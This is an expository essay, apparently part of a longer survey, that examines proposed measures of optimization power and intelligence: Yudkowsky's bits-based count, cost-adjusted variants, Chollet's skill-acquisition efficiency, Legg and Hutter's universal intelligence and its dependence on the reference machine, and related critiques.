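He wanted steady optimization to produce exponential growth, because optimizers can use what they gain to gain more. But the result depends on where the zero of utility is set. In the three-outcome example, guaranteeing the middle outcome raises expected utility by 29 per cent over the baseline. If we add 100 to all the utilities, the same improvement is only 0.65 per cent. If we move the zero to the baseline's expected utility, the formula divides by zero.

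Altair tried to defend a natural zero for utility. Nothing can optimize without resources such as energy, so having no resources might count as zero utility. But this would make utility depend on what a system needs in order to act, which ordinary utility theory doesn't require, and he was uncomfortable with the formula. One reader advised him to drop the exponential requirement and use the rate of change of expected utility. That measure doesn't depend on where zero is set, but it still depends on the unit of utility.

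### When bits add up

Counting in bits is attractive partly because scores for separate tasks seem to add up. In an example of Armstrong's, a system scores 2 bits by reaching the best quarter of outcomes in one task and 3 bits by reaching the best eighth in another. If the tasks are independent under the baseline, the chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, which is 5 bits.

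The bits for two outcomes add up only if the outcomes are independent. If one switch controls two lamps, and the switch is equally likely to be on or off, finding either lamp lit scores 1 bit, and finding both lit also scores 1 bit, not 2.

Even for independent tasks, the sum can differ from the score of the combined result. Yudkowsky's formula needs a total ordering of outcomes, and "at least as well in both" gives only a partial one. Suppose we throw two dice and rank the results by their total. A five on one die scores 1.58 bits, so two fives add up to 3.17 bits. But six of the 36 possible throws total ten or more, so the pair scores only 2.58 bits. A six scores 2.58 bits and a one scores zero, but as a pair they score only 0.78 bits. The sum is right for two sixes, and for two perfect drives to the airport, because no other result is as good.

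Ranking pairs by their total bits wouldn't solve this. If both tasks have finely graded outcomes, two results of 2 bits add up to 4, but two random results will total at least 4 bits about 24 per cent of the time, so the pair scores only 2.08 bits. Scores in bits are p-values on a logarithmic scale, so adding them is the same as multiplying the p-values, which doesn't in general give the p-value of the combined result.

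Adding scores also requires deciding what counts as a separate task. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once and could regard all its later wins as results of that work. Deep Blue had to find good moves in every game, so each win adds to the count of its own results.

With Altair's measure of a rise in the ordering, the scores for successive steps always add up to the score for the whole rise if the baseline stays the same. For the three coins, going from one head to three scores 2.81 bits, 0.81 for the second head and 2 for the third. Garrabrant's measure doesn't have this property. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step scores 0.74 bits. If the chance first rises to 0.7, and 0.7 becomes the new baseline, the two steps score 0.13 and 0.22 bits, a total of 0.35. MacDermott and colleagues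 thought conditions on sequences of steps were the most promising direction for further work, but didn't pursue it.

### Whether an ordering is enough

Altair now thinks that utilities are the wrong test. In 2012 he thought ignoring them lost something, because two processes could get the same score even if one of them had missed far better outcomes. By 2023, in *Draft introduction to optimization*, he held that measuring optimization requires knowing which states are better but not how much better. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* he added that he had never needed to put weights on the ordering. On this view, monotonicity and zero for no change are conditions on how an agent should choose between gambles, so failing them is not a defect in a measure of optimization.

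This reply is good when there is a single definite result. People who share a baseline and an ordering will calculate the same number of bits, a better outcome never scores lower than a worse one, and rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score. Altair considered only deterministic systems, in which each starting state leads to one trajectory, so he had no gambles to compare.

The reply doesn't justify averaging the bits. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares two agents under uncertainty. One has an even chance of reaching the best state or the third best. The other reaches the second-best state 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. The ordering of states alone can't rank the two agents, as in Altair's example with five states. The essay points out that converting states into bits and maximizing the average turns optimization back into the pursuit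 of a numerical reward.

That reward also changes with the baseline. If these are the only four states and are equally likely, the agent that gambles on the best state averages 1.21 bits and the more cautious agent 0.99. If the baseline probabilities are instead 10, 1, 80 and 9 per cent, from best to worst, the chance of doing at least as well as the second-best state is 11 per cent, close to the 10 per cent chance of reaching the best, while the chance of doing at least as well as the third is 91 per cent. The cautious agent now averages 3.15 bits and the gambler 1.73, although neither the agents nor the ordering has changed.

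We can still compare some processes without averaging. If one process is at least as likely as another to reach or exceed each level of the ordering, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the ordering. Its average score in bits is also at least as high, whatever the baseline. But this test can't rank a guarantee of the middle of three outcomes against a gamble between the best and the worst, because the guarantee is more likely to avoid the worst and only the gamble can reach the best. So a total ordering of outcomes gives only a partial ordering of processes, unless we add something such as utilities.

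## From optimization power to intelligence: counting cost and breadth

Suppose a lock has a million combinations and only one opens it. A thief who tries them one by one eventually opens the lock and scores 19.9 bits of optimization power. A locksmith who feels how the mechanism moves and opens it in a minute gets the same score, because the outcome is the same. Most people would call only the locksmith's method intelligent.

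In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a critic objected that Yudkowsky's count gives the highest possible score to exhaustive search, which tries every option. Another participant replied that the count already includes time and memory indirectly. If someone will smash an AI in a year and its search would take longer, the AI achieves nothing and scores nothing. The critic answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it. The other participant agreed and said that a score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, not to an algorithm. Scoring whole systems stops hopelessly slow searches from getting the highest score, but it doesn't distinguish the thief from the locksmith, since both finish.

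Another commenter compared two tasks. In the first, a program receives two numbers, x and z, and must find the y for which x + y = z. In the second, it receives a logical formula and must choose which variables to make true so that the whole formula is true. If y can be any number up to 300 binary digits long, one possibility in 2³⁰⁰ is right. A formula with 300 variables can also have exactly one solution, so a right answer to either task scores 300 bits. Subtraction is easy, but no known method is fast for every formula. The commenter concluded that, by this measure, a calculator program is as powerful as a machine that could solve any problem whose answers are easy to check.

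### Ten million identical bits

Toby, probably the philosopher Toby Ord, made a similar complaint in 2008. In his example, ten million identical bits score higher than a pleasant song, although they are far easier to produce.

Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) prompted the same question, and he answered in the discussion that one can ask how early a program that produces a right string would appear in a list of all possible programs, rather than how rare the right strings are among all strings. A program that prints only ones would appear very early. Suppose it is 100 bits long, and the shortest program that writes a pleasant song is 100,000 bits long. With random programs as the baseline, the two tasks score very roughly 100 and 100,000 bits, so the song scores higher.

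Yudkowsky's other reply, that random guessing would find the song sooner, assumed a tester that answers only "good" or "bad". The rejoinder was that a graded scale would again make the identical bits easy to find. If the tester reports how many neighbouring pairs of bits differ, one can work along the string, flipping everything after each position and keeping the flip if the number falls. This takes fewer than ten million tests, while random submissions would take about 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. A procedure this simple is unlikely to turn random bits into a song.

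Moving up a level handles Toby's example well, but it can't explain why logical formulas are harder to solve than subtraction problems. A program that tries every combination of true and false is also a few lines long. It differs from a subtraction program mainly in how long it takes to run, so a measure of intelligence needs to count running time as well as program length.

### Efficient cross-domain optimization

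Money raises optimization power too. In the discussion of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how Yudkowsky's idea of intelligence differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. One reader answered that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone uses the work of the engineers who designed it. Another imagined telling a village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot would then have far more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* makes the same point about a billion dollars, which would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals in many environments. Conversely, a brilliant program with no connection to the outside world would score zero, because it couldn't steer anything.

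Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" refers to breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess, but if Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have predicted or prevented it.

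For the "efficient" part, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, from a series that revisited his essays, gives the alternative of dividing by the amount of optimization that went into making the system.

Natural selection shows why Yudkowsky wanted to count both resources and breadth. It works across many domains, having made both the bee and the beaver, but it took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10⁴⁴ experiments. He is confident that human engineers with the same time and number of experiments would make products "overwhelmingly superior to biology". The claim seems plausible, though nobody can run that comparison. He has also called evolution the case of design with zero intelligence. That goes too far if zero means blind search, because the best of 10⁴⁴ random samples would score only about 147 bits,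 while Kimura estimated that selection has accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the Cambrian.

### What the definition has to do

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky wants a definition of intelligence that separates what a thing does from the form it takes. He thinks the Turing test is unhelpful in the same way as knowing that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. He also wants the definition to give quantities that aren't tailored to humans, since the Wright brothers would have learned little from a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon.

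Two further requirements rule out averaging the utility a system achieves as a measure of intelligence. The measure should let us compare minds with different utility functions, whose units have no common scale. It should also let us recognise intelligence by observation, without first assuming that a thing has a utility function.

The definition should give credit for creative shortcuts, such as ignoring the rules of chess and taking the opponent's queen off the board, so it can't be a chess rating. It should also give a very high rating to anything that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy, but not to anything that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to.

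Yudkowsky also wanted a practical test, but gave it up because it conflicts with allowing shortcuts and comparing different utility functions. He regards the definition as an ideal that practical methods can only approximate. That is reasonable, but it means the definition alone rarely settles which of two actual systems is more intelligent. Toby asked for a worked example that gave a figure for intelligence instead of optimization power, but the discussion doesn't contain one.

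### Hanson's production function

Hanson objected that "simply 'dividing by the resources used' makes little sense", and recommended a production function instead. Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on inputs, such as how much more bread a bakery could make with a second oven and the same labour and flour. For a mind, the inputs might include computing time, memory and the quality of its methods. Hanson thought the hard part was grouping varied tasks and inputs sensibly and deciding which inputs count as intelligence.

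Yudkowsky agreed that his division was naive. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion arithmetic operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. This makes sense because a random sampler that reached 40 bits with a trillion operations would reach only about 41 with two trillion.

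The ratio also rates the same method differently depending on how many samples it takes. If outcomes are finely graded, the best of a thousand random samples scores about 11 bits on average, and the best of a million scores about 21, so the number of bits per sample is about 500 times lower with a million samples. A single random guess averages 1.44 bits, the highest ratio for any number of samples, so by this standard stopping after one guess would be the most intelligent choice.

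Other ratios have similar problems. On a mailing list, Mahoney pointed out that a proposed measure based on output and resource use would reward a one-line program that prints "paperclip" forever. Richard Kennaway suggested counting bits per second in the discussion of MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), but this makes the score proportional to clock speed. Kennaway recognized that this is a problem, because a desk calculator doesn't become intelligent by running a billion times faster.

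Yudkowsky was not convinced that a production function would do better. The rate at which output rises with one input is itself a ratio of a small increase in output to a small increase in input. Adding up inputs or outputs also requires interchangeable units, like loaves or hours of computing. Information is different, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. If someone draws on a thousand unique memories to write a unique essay, it isn't clear how much input they have used or how much output they have produced.

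Economists get round this by using market prices, but Yudkowsky replied that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. Prices are especially unhelpful for measuring how smart a whole economy is, because the economy's own judgement sets them. They are also of little use for measuring minds unlike ours. Yudkowsky asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, since the market value of human IQ comes from differences between people.

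He considered weighting resources by how much the mind itself values them. Steve Omohundro had argued that an AI that allocates its resources well could gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. If we assume that a mind allocates its resources this well, its choices show what each resource is worth to it. But if it prefers two more processors to one more unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether processors are that useful to it or whether it just uses memory badly. Assuming that the mind allocates its resources well takes for granted part of what we wanted to measure.

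Hanson's approach seems better for comparing versions of one system on one task, where we can change a single input and see the result. Neither approach gives a single figure for intelligence without a rule for weighing different resources against each other.

### A partial ordering

Yudkowsky wrote that he "might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences", determined partly by the resources each one uses. He described dividing optimization power by total resources as hand-waving, meant to remind people to take resources into account.

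Suppose three programs find equally good solutions to the same problem. The first uses one gigabyte of memory and takes an hour. The second uses two gigabytes and takes two hours, so it ranks below the first. The third uses two gigabytes but takes only half an hour. Whether it ranks above or below the first depends on how we weigh memory against time, which the problem doesn't determine.

Optimization power was a promising way to measure intelligence as a single quantity because, given a baseline and an ordering, we can score any two outcomes in bits and compare them. Once we also count cost, we can't rank some pairs of minds, even on one task with an agreed goal. To count breadth, we must also decide how to weight different tasks. Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution with engineers still holds, because he gives both the same resources. A partial ordering allows comparisons like that one,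 but we can't use it to measure how much more intelligent the engineers are.

### Counting what a system had to learn

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, counts a different cost. He argues that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. With simpler symbols than his, the formula is

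intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × G / (P + E) ]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and w is the value the analyst places on it. The sum runs over the possible courses of training that bring the system to that level, and p is the probability of each. The other three terms are fractions of the information in the shortest program that could succeed at the task. G, the generalization difficulty, is the fraction missing from the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. P, for priors, is the fraction the system had at the start. E, for experience, is the fraction that measures the relevant new information it receives in training.

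Suppose the shortest successful program is 1,000 bits long, and half its information is missing from the best training solution, so G is 0.5. Suppose also that w and θ are 1 and there is only one course of training. A learner that starts with 500 of the bits and picks up the other 500 in training scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If it keeps forgetting and has to take in 1,500 bits in training instead, it scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.25.

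A system with the whole solution built in has P = 1 and E = 0, so it scores 0.5, the same as the good learner. The formula penalizes built-in and learned bits equally. The system scores lower than the learner only on other tasks, where its built-in solution is useless and it scores zero. Chollet's measure therefore needs a broad range of tasks to work as he intends, and someone has to choose the tasks and their values.

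The formula leaves out computing time, though Chollet mentions that it and energy could be included. A learner would therefore not be penalized for finding its solutions by testing every possible program, so exhaustive search could again get the top score, provided it happened inside the learner. Like Kosoy's measure, the formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

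### Counting the cost of the search

Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025) put the cost of searching at the centre of *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, a paper about problem-solving in living things with and without brains. Their measure, search efficiency, compares a system with blind search on the same problem:

search efficiency = log₁₀(cost of blind search / actual cost)

A score of 3 means that the system solves the problem for a thousandth of what blind search would cost.

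For the lock, a blind searcher who picks combinations at random, without remembering which ones have failed, needs a million attempts on average, or five million seconds at five seconds each. The thief who goes through the combinations in order needs half as many attempts on average, and the formula gives him a score of 0.3. The locksmith takes 60 seconds and scores 4.9, although he and the thief have the same optimization power.

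Search efficiency is optimization power minus the logarithm of the cost, whereas Yudkowsky divided optimization power by the cost itself. In powers of ten, opening the lock is a one-in-10⁶ result, so its optimization power is 6. The locksmith's minute costs as much as 12 blind attempts, and the logarithm of 12 is about 1.1, so the search efficiency is 4.9. Under this measure, Yudkowsky's two minds no longer tie. If a blind attempt costs the same for both, doubling the number of operations lowers the second mind's score by one bit, leaving it 39 bits ahead.

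Chis-Ciure and Levin apply the measure to amoebae moving towards a chemical signal and to planarian flatworms in a barium solution. Barium makes the worms' heads degenerate, but the worms then grow new heads that can tolerate it. Under assumptions meant to underestimate the organisms, the amoebae score around 2 and the flatworms around 21, so blind search would need about 10²¹ times the resources the worms use to solve their problem.

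The flatworm's higher score doesn't make it more intelligent than an amoeba. Blind search can find a nearby source of a chemical with fairly little effort, so even a perfect navigator couldn't score 21 on the amoeba's problem. The worm's score also depends on how many genes the imaginary blind search can change. Each additional gene that must be in the correct one of two states doubles the effort blind search requires and adds 0.3 to the score. The measure is most useful for comparing two systems on the same problem, using the same assumptions about blind search.

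### When the budget decides the ranking

Even then, the ranking can depend on how much computing time each system may use. Suppose two programs design antennas. Program A starts improving its design immediately and gains 5 bits each time its computing time increases tenfold. Program B uses the first ten seconds to build a model of how antennas work, then gains 20 bits for each tenfold increase.

| Time allowed | Program A | Program B |
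|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 seconds | 15 bits | 0 bits |
| 100 seconds | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| 1,000 seconds | 25 bits | 40 bits |
| 10,000 seconds | 30 bits | 60 bits |

A is better with less than 100 seconds and B is better with more. Dividing by time doesn't change which is better at a given budget, because both programs have used the same amount of time. If we average over budgets instead, the result depends on which budgets we include. Both programs average 20 bits over the three middle rows. If we add the one-second row, A averages 17.5 bits and B averages 15. If we add the 10,000-second row instead, A averages 22.5 and B averages 30.

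Search efficiency has a similar problem, because one has to choose how good a solution to ask for. A reaches 15 bits in 10 seconds, while B takes 56 seconds. To reach 30 bits, A takes 10,000 seconds and B takes 316. If blind search tries one design per second, A's search efficiency is 3.5 and B's is 2.8 at 15 bits, but at 30 bits A's is 5.0 and B's is 6.5.

Such crossings are common in computing. Which of two sorting algorithms is better, for example, can depend on the length of the list. Insertion sort, which puts items into place one at a time, is usually faster on very short lists than merge sort, which splits the list and merges the sorted parts, but merge sort is far faster on long lists.

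People disagree about how steeply the curves rise for minds. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives arguments on both sides. One is that most interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. The other is that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The crossing doesn't depend on which argument is right. Both antenna programs need exponentially more time for each equal gain, and their curves still cross because one starts sooner and the other climbs faster.

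A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* noticed this gap in Yudkowsky's example of the two minds. We know how the first performs with a trillion operations and the second with two trillion, but not how either would perform with the other's number of operations. The reader suggested treating scalability, the ability to use additional resources, as one dimension of intelligence. Program B would rank higher on that dimension, but program A would still be the better choice for anyone who needed an antenna design in ten seconds.

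## The view that intelligence can be defined as one number

To rank the two antenna programs overall, someone has to decide how much each time budget counts. Ranking minds requires a similar decision for every task they might face. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general rule that includes every task a computer could set and gives more weight to tasks with shorter descriptions. The result, universal intelligence, is a single number for any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program.

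### From expert definitions to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, stressed judgement and adapting to circumstances. Robert Sternberg stressed achieving what one wants in life within one's own culture. Legg and Hutter found three ideas behind most of the definitions: an individual interacts with its surroundings, it can succeed or fail there, and it has to learn because it doesn't know those surroundings in advance. They concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places this definition among those closest to a consensus.

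They also wanted an absolute measure. An IQ score compares a person with a reference group, so a machine's IQ would fall whenever other machines improved.

In the formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. For example, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, guessing one head every time is best and wins half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The agent has to learn the goal from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

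When agents are scored by their total reward, their ranking can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per round. The explorer is behind by 36 to 90 after 100 rounds, but ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Discounting later rewards would fix how much each round counts, but someone would have to choose the discount rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1, so how much early success counts depends on the environment.

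The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose probabilities a program can calculate. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

As with Kosoy's measure, nobody can calculate this number exactly. Legg and Hutter compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, but people can still test for many kinds of pattern, and the definition is how they know what to look for.

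### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Some must count for more than others, but this alone doesn't determine which.

Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they already reward a preference for simplicity, as does weighting simple environments more heavily.

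The preference need not lead to the best result every time. In another of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player wins a note for each yes, but at the thirteenth yes the stranger shoots the player. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no at that point and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the more intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given what the player knew. They average over many environments to credit good choices rather than luck.

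A complex environment can be easy, since it might give full reward whatever the agent does. The weights depend on complexity because the agent has to work out which environment it is in, and Occam's razor applies to its explanations of the world, not to its solutions.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula. One can advise an agent to try simple explanations first without thinking that success in simple worlds is worth more. The advice justifies valuing that success more only if simple worlds are also more likely. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), Samuel Alexander objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a K of 100 or less, even though almost all environments have a K above 100.

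### What the measure ranks

An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit any pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low, since it can only play chess. A basic learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. One that remembers the last two rounds does better still, because it can earn rewards that come from alternating between two actions.

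An agent that plans ahead scores higher still. In a playground environment, resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward each round. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns several times as much as resting for both rounds. The learners that consider only the next reward stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves.

AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. No computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the score as a continuum that ends at AIXI, so it doesn't have to set exact thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence (ASI).

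It is unclear where people fall on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and Legg and Hutter allow that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than a person.

They leave out the resources an agent uses, which Yudkowsky wanted to count. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would also give a top score to a gigantic table of precomputed answers. Their formula penalises a thief who needs half a million attempts to open a lock, provided the environment rewards early success, but it ignores how much computing an agent does between actions.

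### Changing the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Formally, one has to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents earn the following rewards:

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
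| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256, and B scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028 = 0.241. A therefore ranks higher, although B does better in two of the three environments.

In another language, the first environment might take 3 bits to describe and the second 2. A then scores 0.169 and B 0.303, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed. A ranks higher only if the first environment has more than 58 per cent of the total weight. That environment has 62 per cent in the first language and 31 per cent in the second.

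A standard theorem limits how much K can depend on the choice of language. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so K can change by at most the translator's length. A few hundred bits hardly matter for long descriptions, but they can matter here, because a change of one bit reversed the ranking, and a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

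Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad this can get. They discount rewards so that every score lies between 0 and 1, and they use a slightly wider class of environments. They allow any "universal" weights, which give every environment in the class a positive weight and add up to at most 1, and they treat choosing the weights as choosing the reference machine. They prove two results for every ε > 0, however small:

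- If an agent is optimal under one set of universal weights, there is another set under which it scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a set of universal weights under which it scores within ε of the maximum.

To prove the first result, they invent an environment in which the optimal agent's first move leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the old weights are scaled down to total 0.001, the formerly optimal agent scores at most 0.001, while any agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999.

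The second result uses an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from a chosen policy, and then never gives reward again. With enough weight on such an environment, doing nothing can be almost the most intelligent policy.

We can't avoid the problem by dropping the weights and ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ranks above any other on this test. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's, and another environment does the reverse. Universal intelligence's ranking of agents therefore comes entirely from the weights.

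### Looking for a natural machine

One could reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. *Universal Intelligence* proposes keeping the reference machine simple and predicts that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. One could also let agents train on sample environments before the test. AIXI could then learn which opening moves to avoid and would score well on any machine.

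Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could require short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the requirement would not rule out every contrived machine. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow a chosen policy for as long as AIXI expects that policy to earn more than, say, 0.001. A translator of about 10 bits is enough to run an ordinary machine's programs on this machine. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy, and a policy of doing nothing is easy to describe.

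Symmetry is a more promising requirement. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let environments give punishments as well as rewards. They show that on suitably symmetric machines, any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. This gives the scale a natural zero, and an agent that does nothing can no longer score close to the maximum. But giving the same extra weight to any environment and its mirror image preserves the symmetry, so many different machines still meet the requirement.

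*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that, for many measures of this kind, there is a single environment in which every agent's expected reward equals its intelligence score. One can picture a game in which chance first picks an environment, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent then plays in it. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected score in one such game, where the choice of reference machine determines the probabilities.

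Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. That seems right, and it applies to the score too. Their theorems show that the formula can't be used to rank agents until someone picks a programming language, though they don't show that the choice between everyday languages makes much difference to which agents count as intelligent.

### No free lunch

It might seem fairer to count all problems equally. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no method would then be better than any other.

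Suppose a learner sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. If all eight strings are equally likely, any rule it uses, such as repeating the second digit, will be right half the time on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a general version. If every way of assigning two labels to a set of objects is equally likely, every learning method will, on average, mislabel half of the objects it hasn't seen. David Wolpert and William Macready proved similar theorems for search.

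Bruce Edmonds cited these theorems as proof that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't apply, because they use weights that aren't uniform. If the simplest strings in the example, 000 and 111, each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each, repeating the second digit is right two thirds of the time.

The reply works only because of which strings get the extra weight. If 010 and 101 get it instead, switching is right two thirds of the time. If 000 and 001 get it, every rule is again right half the time, even though the weights aren't uniform. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) cites a no-free-lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions, so unequal weights are not enough by themselves.

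The best argument for favouring simplicity is that the real world seems to have a lot of structure. If all long strings were equally likely, fewer than one in 500,000 could be shortened by 20 bits or more, so there would be almost nothing to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) stresses that the theorems matter in practice only to the extent that real problems fail to match a learner's assumptions. This supports some preference for simplicity, but it doesn't show that each extra bit should halve an environment's weight, or which language to use when counting bits.

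### A test that computers can run

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the formula into a practical test that avoids calculating K. If we write each environment's program by tossing a coin for each bit, short programs get more weight because they come up more often, so we can just average an agent's rewards over the environments we draw.

Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as their reference machine, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in one round. They also ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

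They tested six kinds of agent, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs. With episodes of 100,000 rounds, the random agent came last. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores its observations came next. Three versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, scored progressively higher, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, came first. MC-AIXI learns slowly, so it lost its advantage in shorter episodes, while the other agents kept their order. As with the antenna programs, the ranking depended on how much time the agents had.

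Small changes to the reference machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the order of the observation and the reward, made little difference. This is some evidence against the worst fears about the choice of machine. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine, and the agents differed so much in sophistication that many other tests would probably have ranked them the same way.

Legg and Veness also discuss an experiment in which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same small artificial environments. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had simple random structures, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, whether a person scores higher than even a very simple program can depend on the choice of environments.

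In an older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, the test-taker fills in missing letters in sequences of known complexity. The next letter in a, d, g, j is m, for example, and this question has a complexity of 9. The measure of complexity includes running time, so computers can calculate it. But measuring complexity for a program of 15 symbols meant running over two trillion programs. The test uses only questions with one answer that is clearly simpler than the rest, which makes the choice of machine matter less. It doesn't measure exploration, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a new C-test for "supraintelligence", with language models as its reference.

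Other recent work changes what the measure counts. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) starts from the ability to produce new examples of a concept. Legg and Hutter's idea is a special case in which the concept is behaviour that earns the most reward in an environment, and the reward signal judges the examples. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes "intelligence density", which credits correct answers that contain new information but not rephrasings of old ones. It uses the length of the shortest program to tell these apart, so it too needs a reference machine.

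### Whether real numbers are fine enough

Even if we agree on a machine, real numbers may be the wrong scale for intelligence. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if we keep taking steps of a fixed size, however small, we eventually pass any given number. Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that intelligence may not have this property.

Suppose there is an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last, and another agent significantly more intelligent than all of them. In Alexander's terms, a scale is accurate if there is some fixed gap r such that one agent is significantly less intelligent than another exactly when its score is at least r lower. No real-number scale can be accurate for these agents. If r were 0.01, for example, scores would rise by at least 1 with every hundred agents in the series, and would eventually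 exceed the score of the agent that is more intelligent than all of them.

The running times of algorithms have this structure. As the input gets longer, an algorithm that takes n² steps becomes far slower than one that takes n, and one that takes n³ becomes far slower still. But an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps eventually becomes slower than any in this series. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes a master agent that designs better and better agents forever but keeps each of them less intelligent than itself. Alexander says it is plausible, but not proven, that intelligence has this structure.

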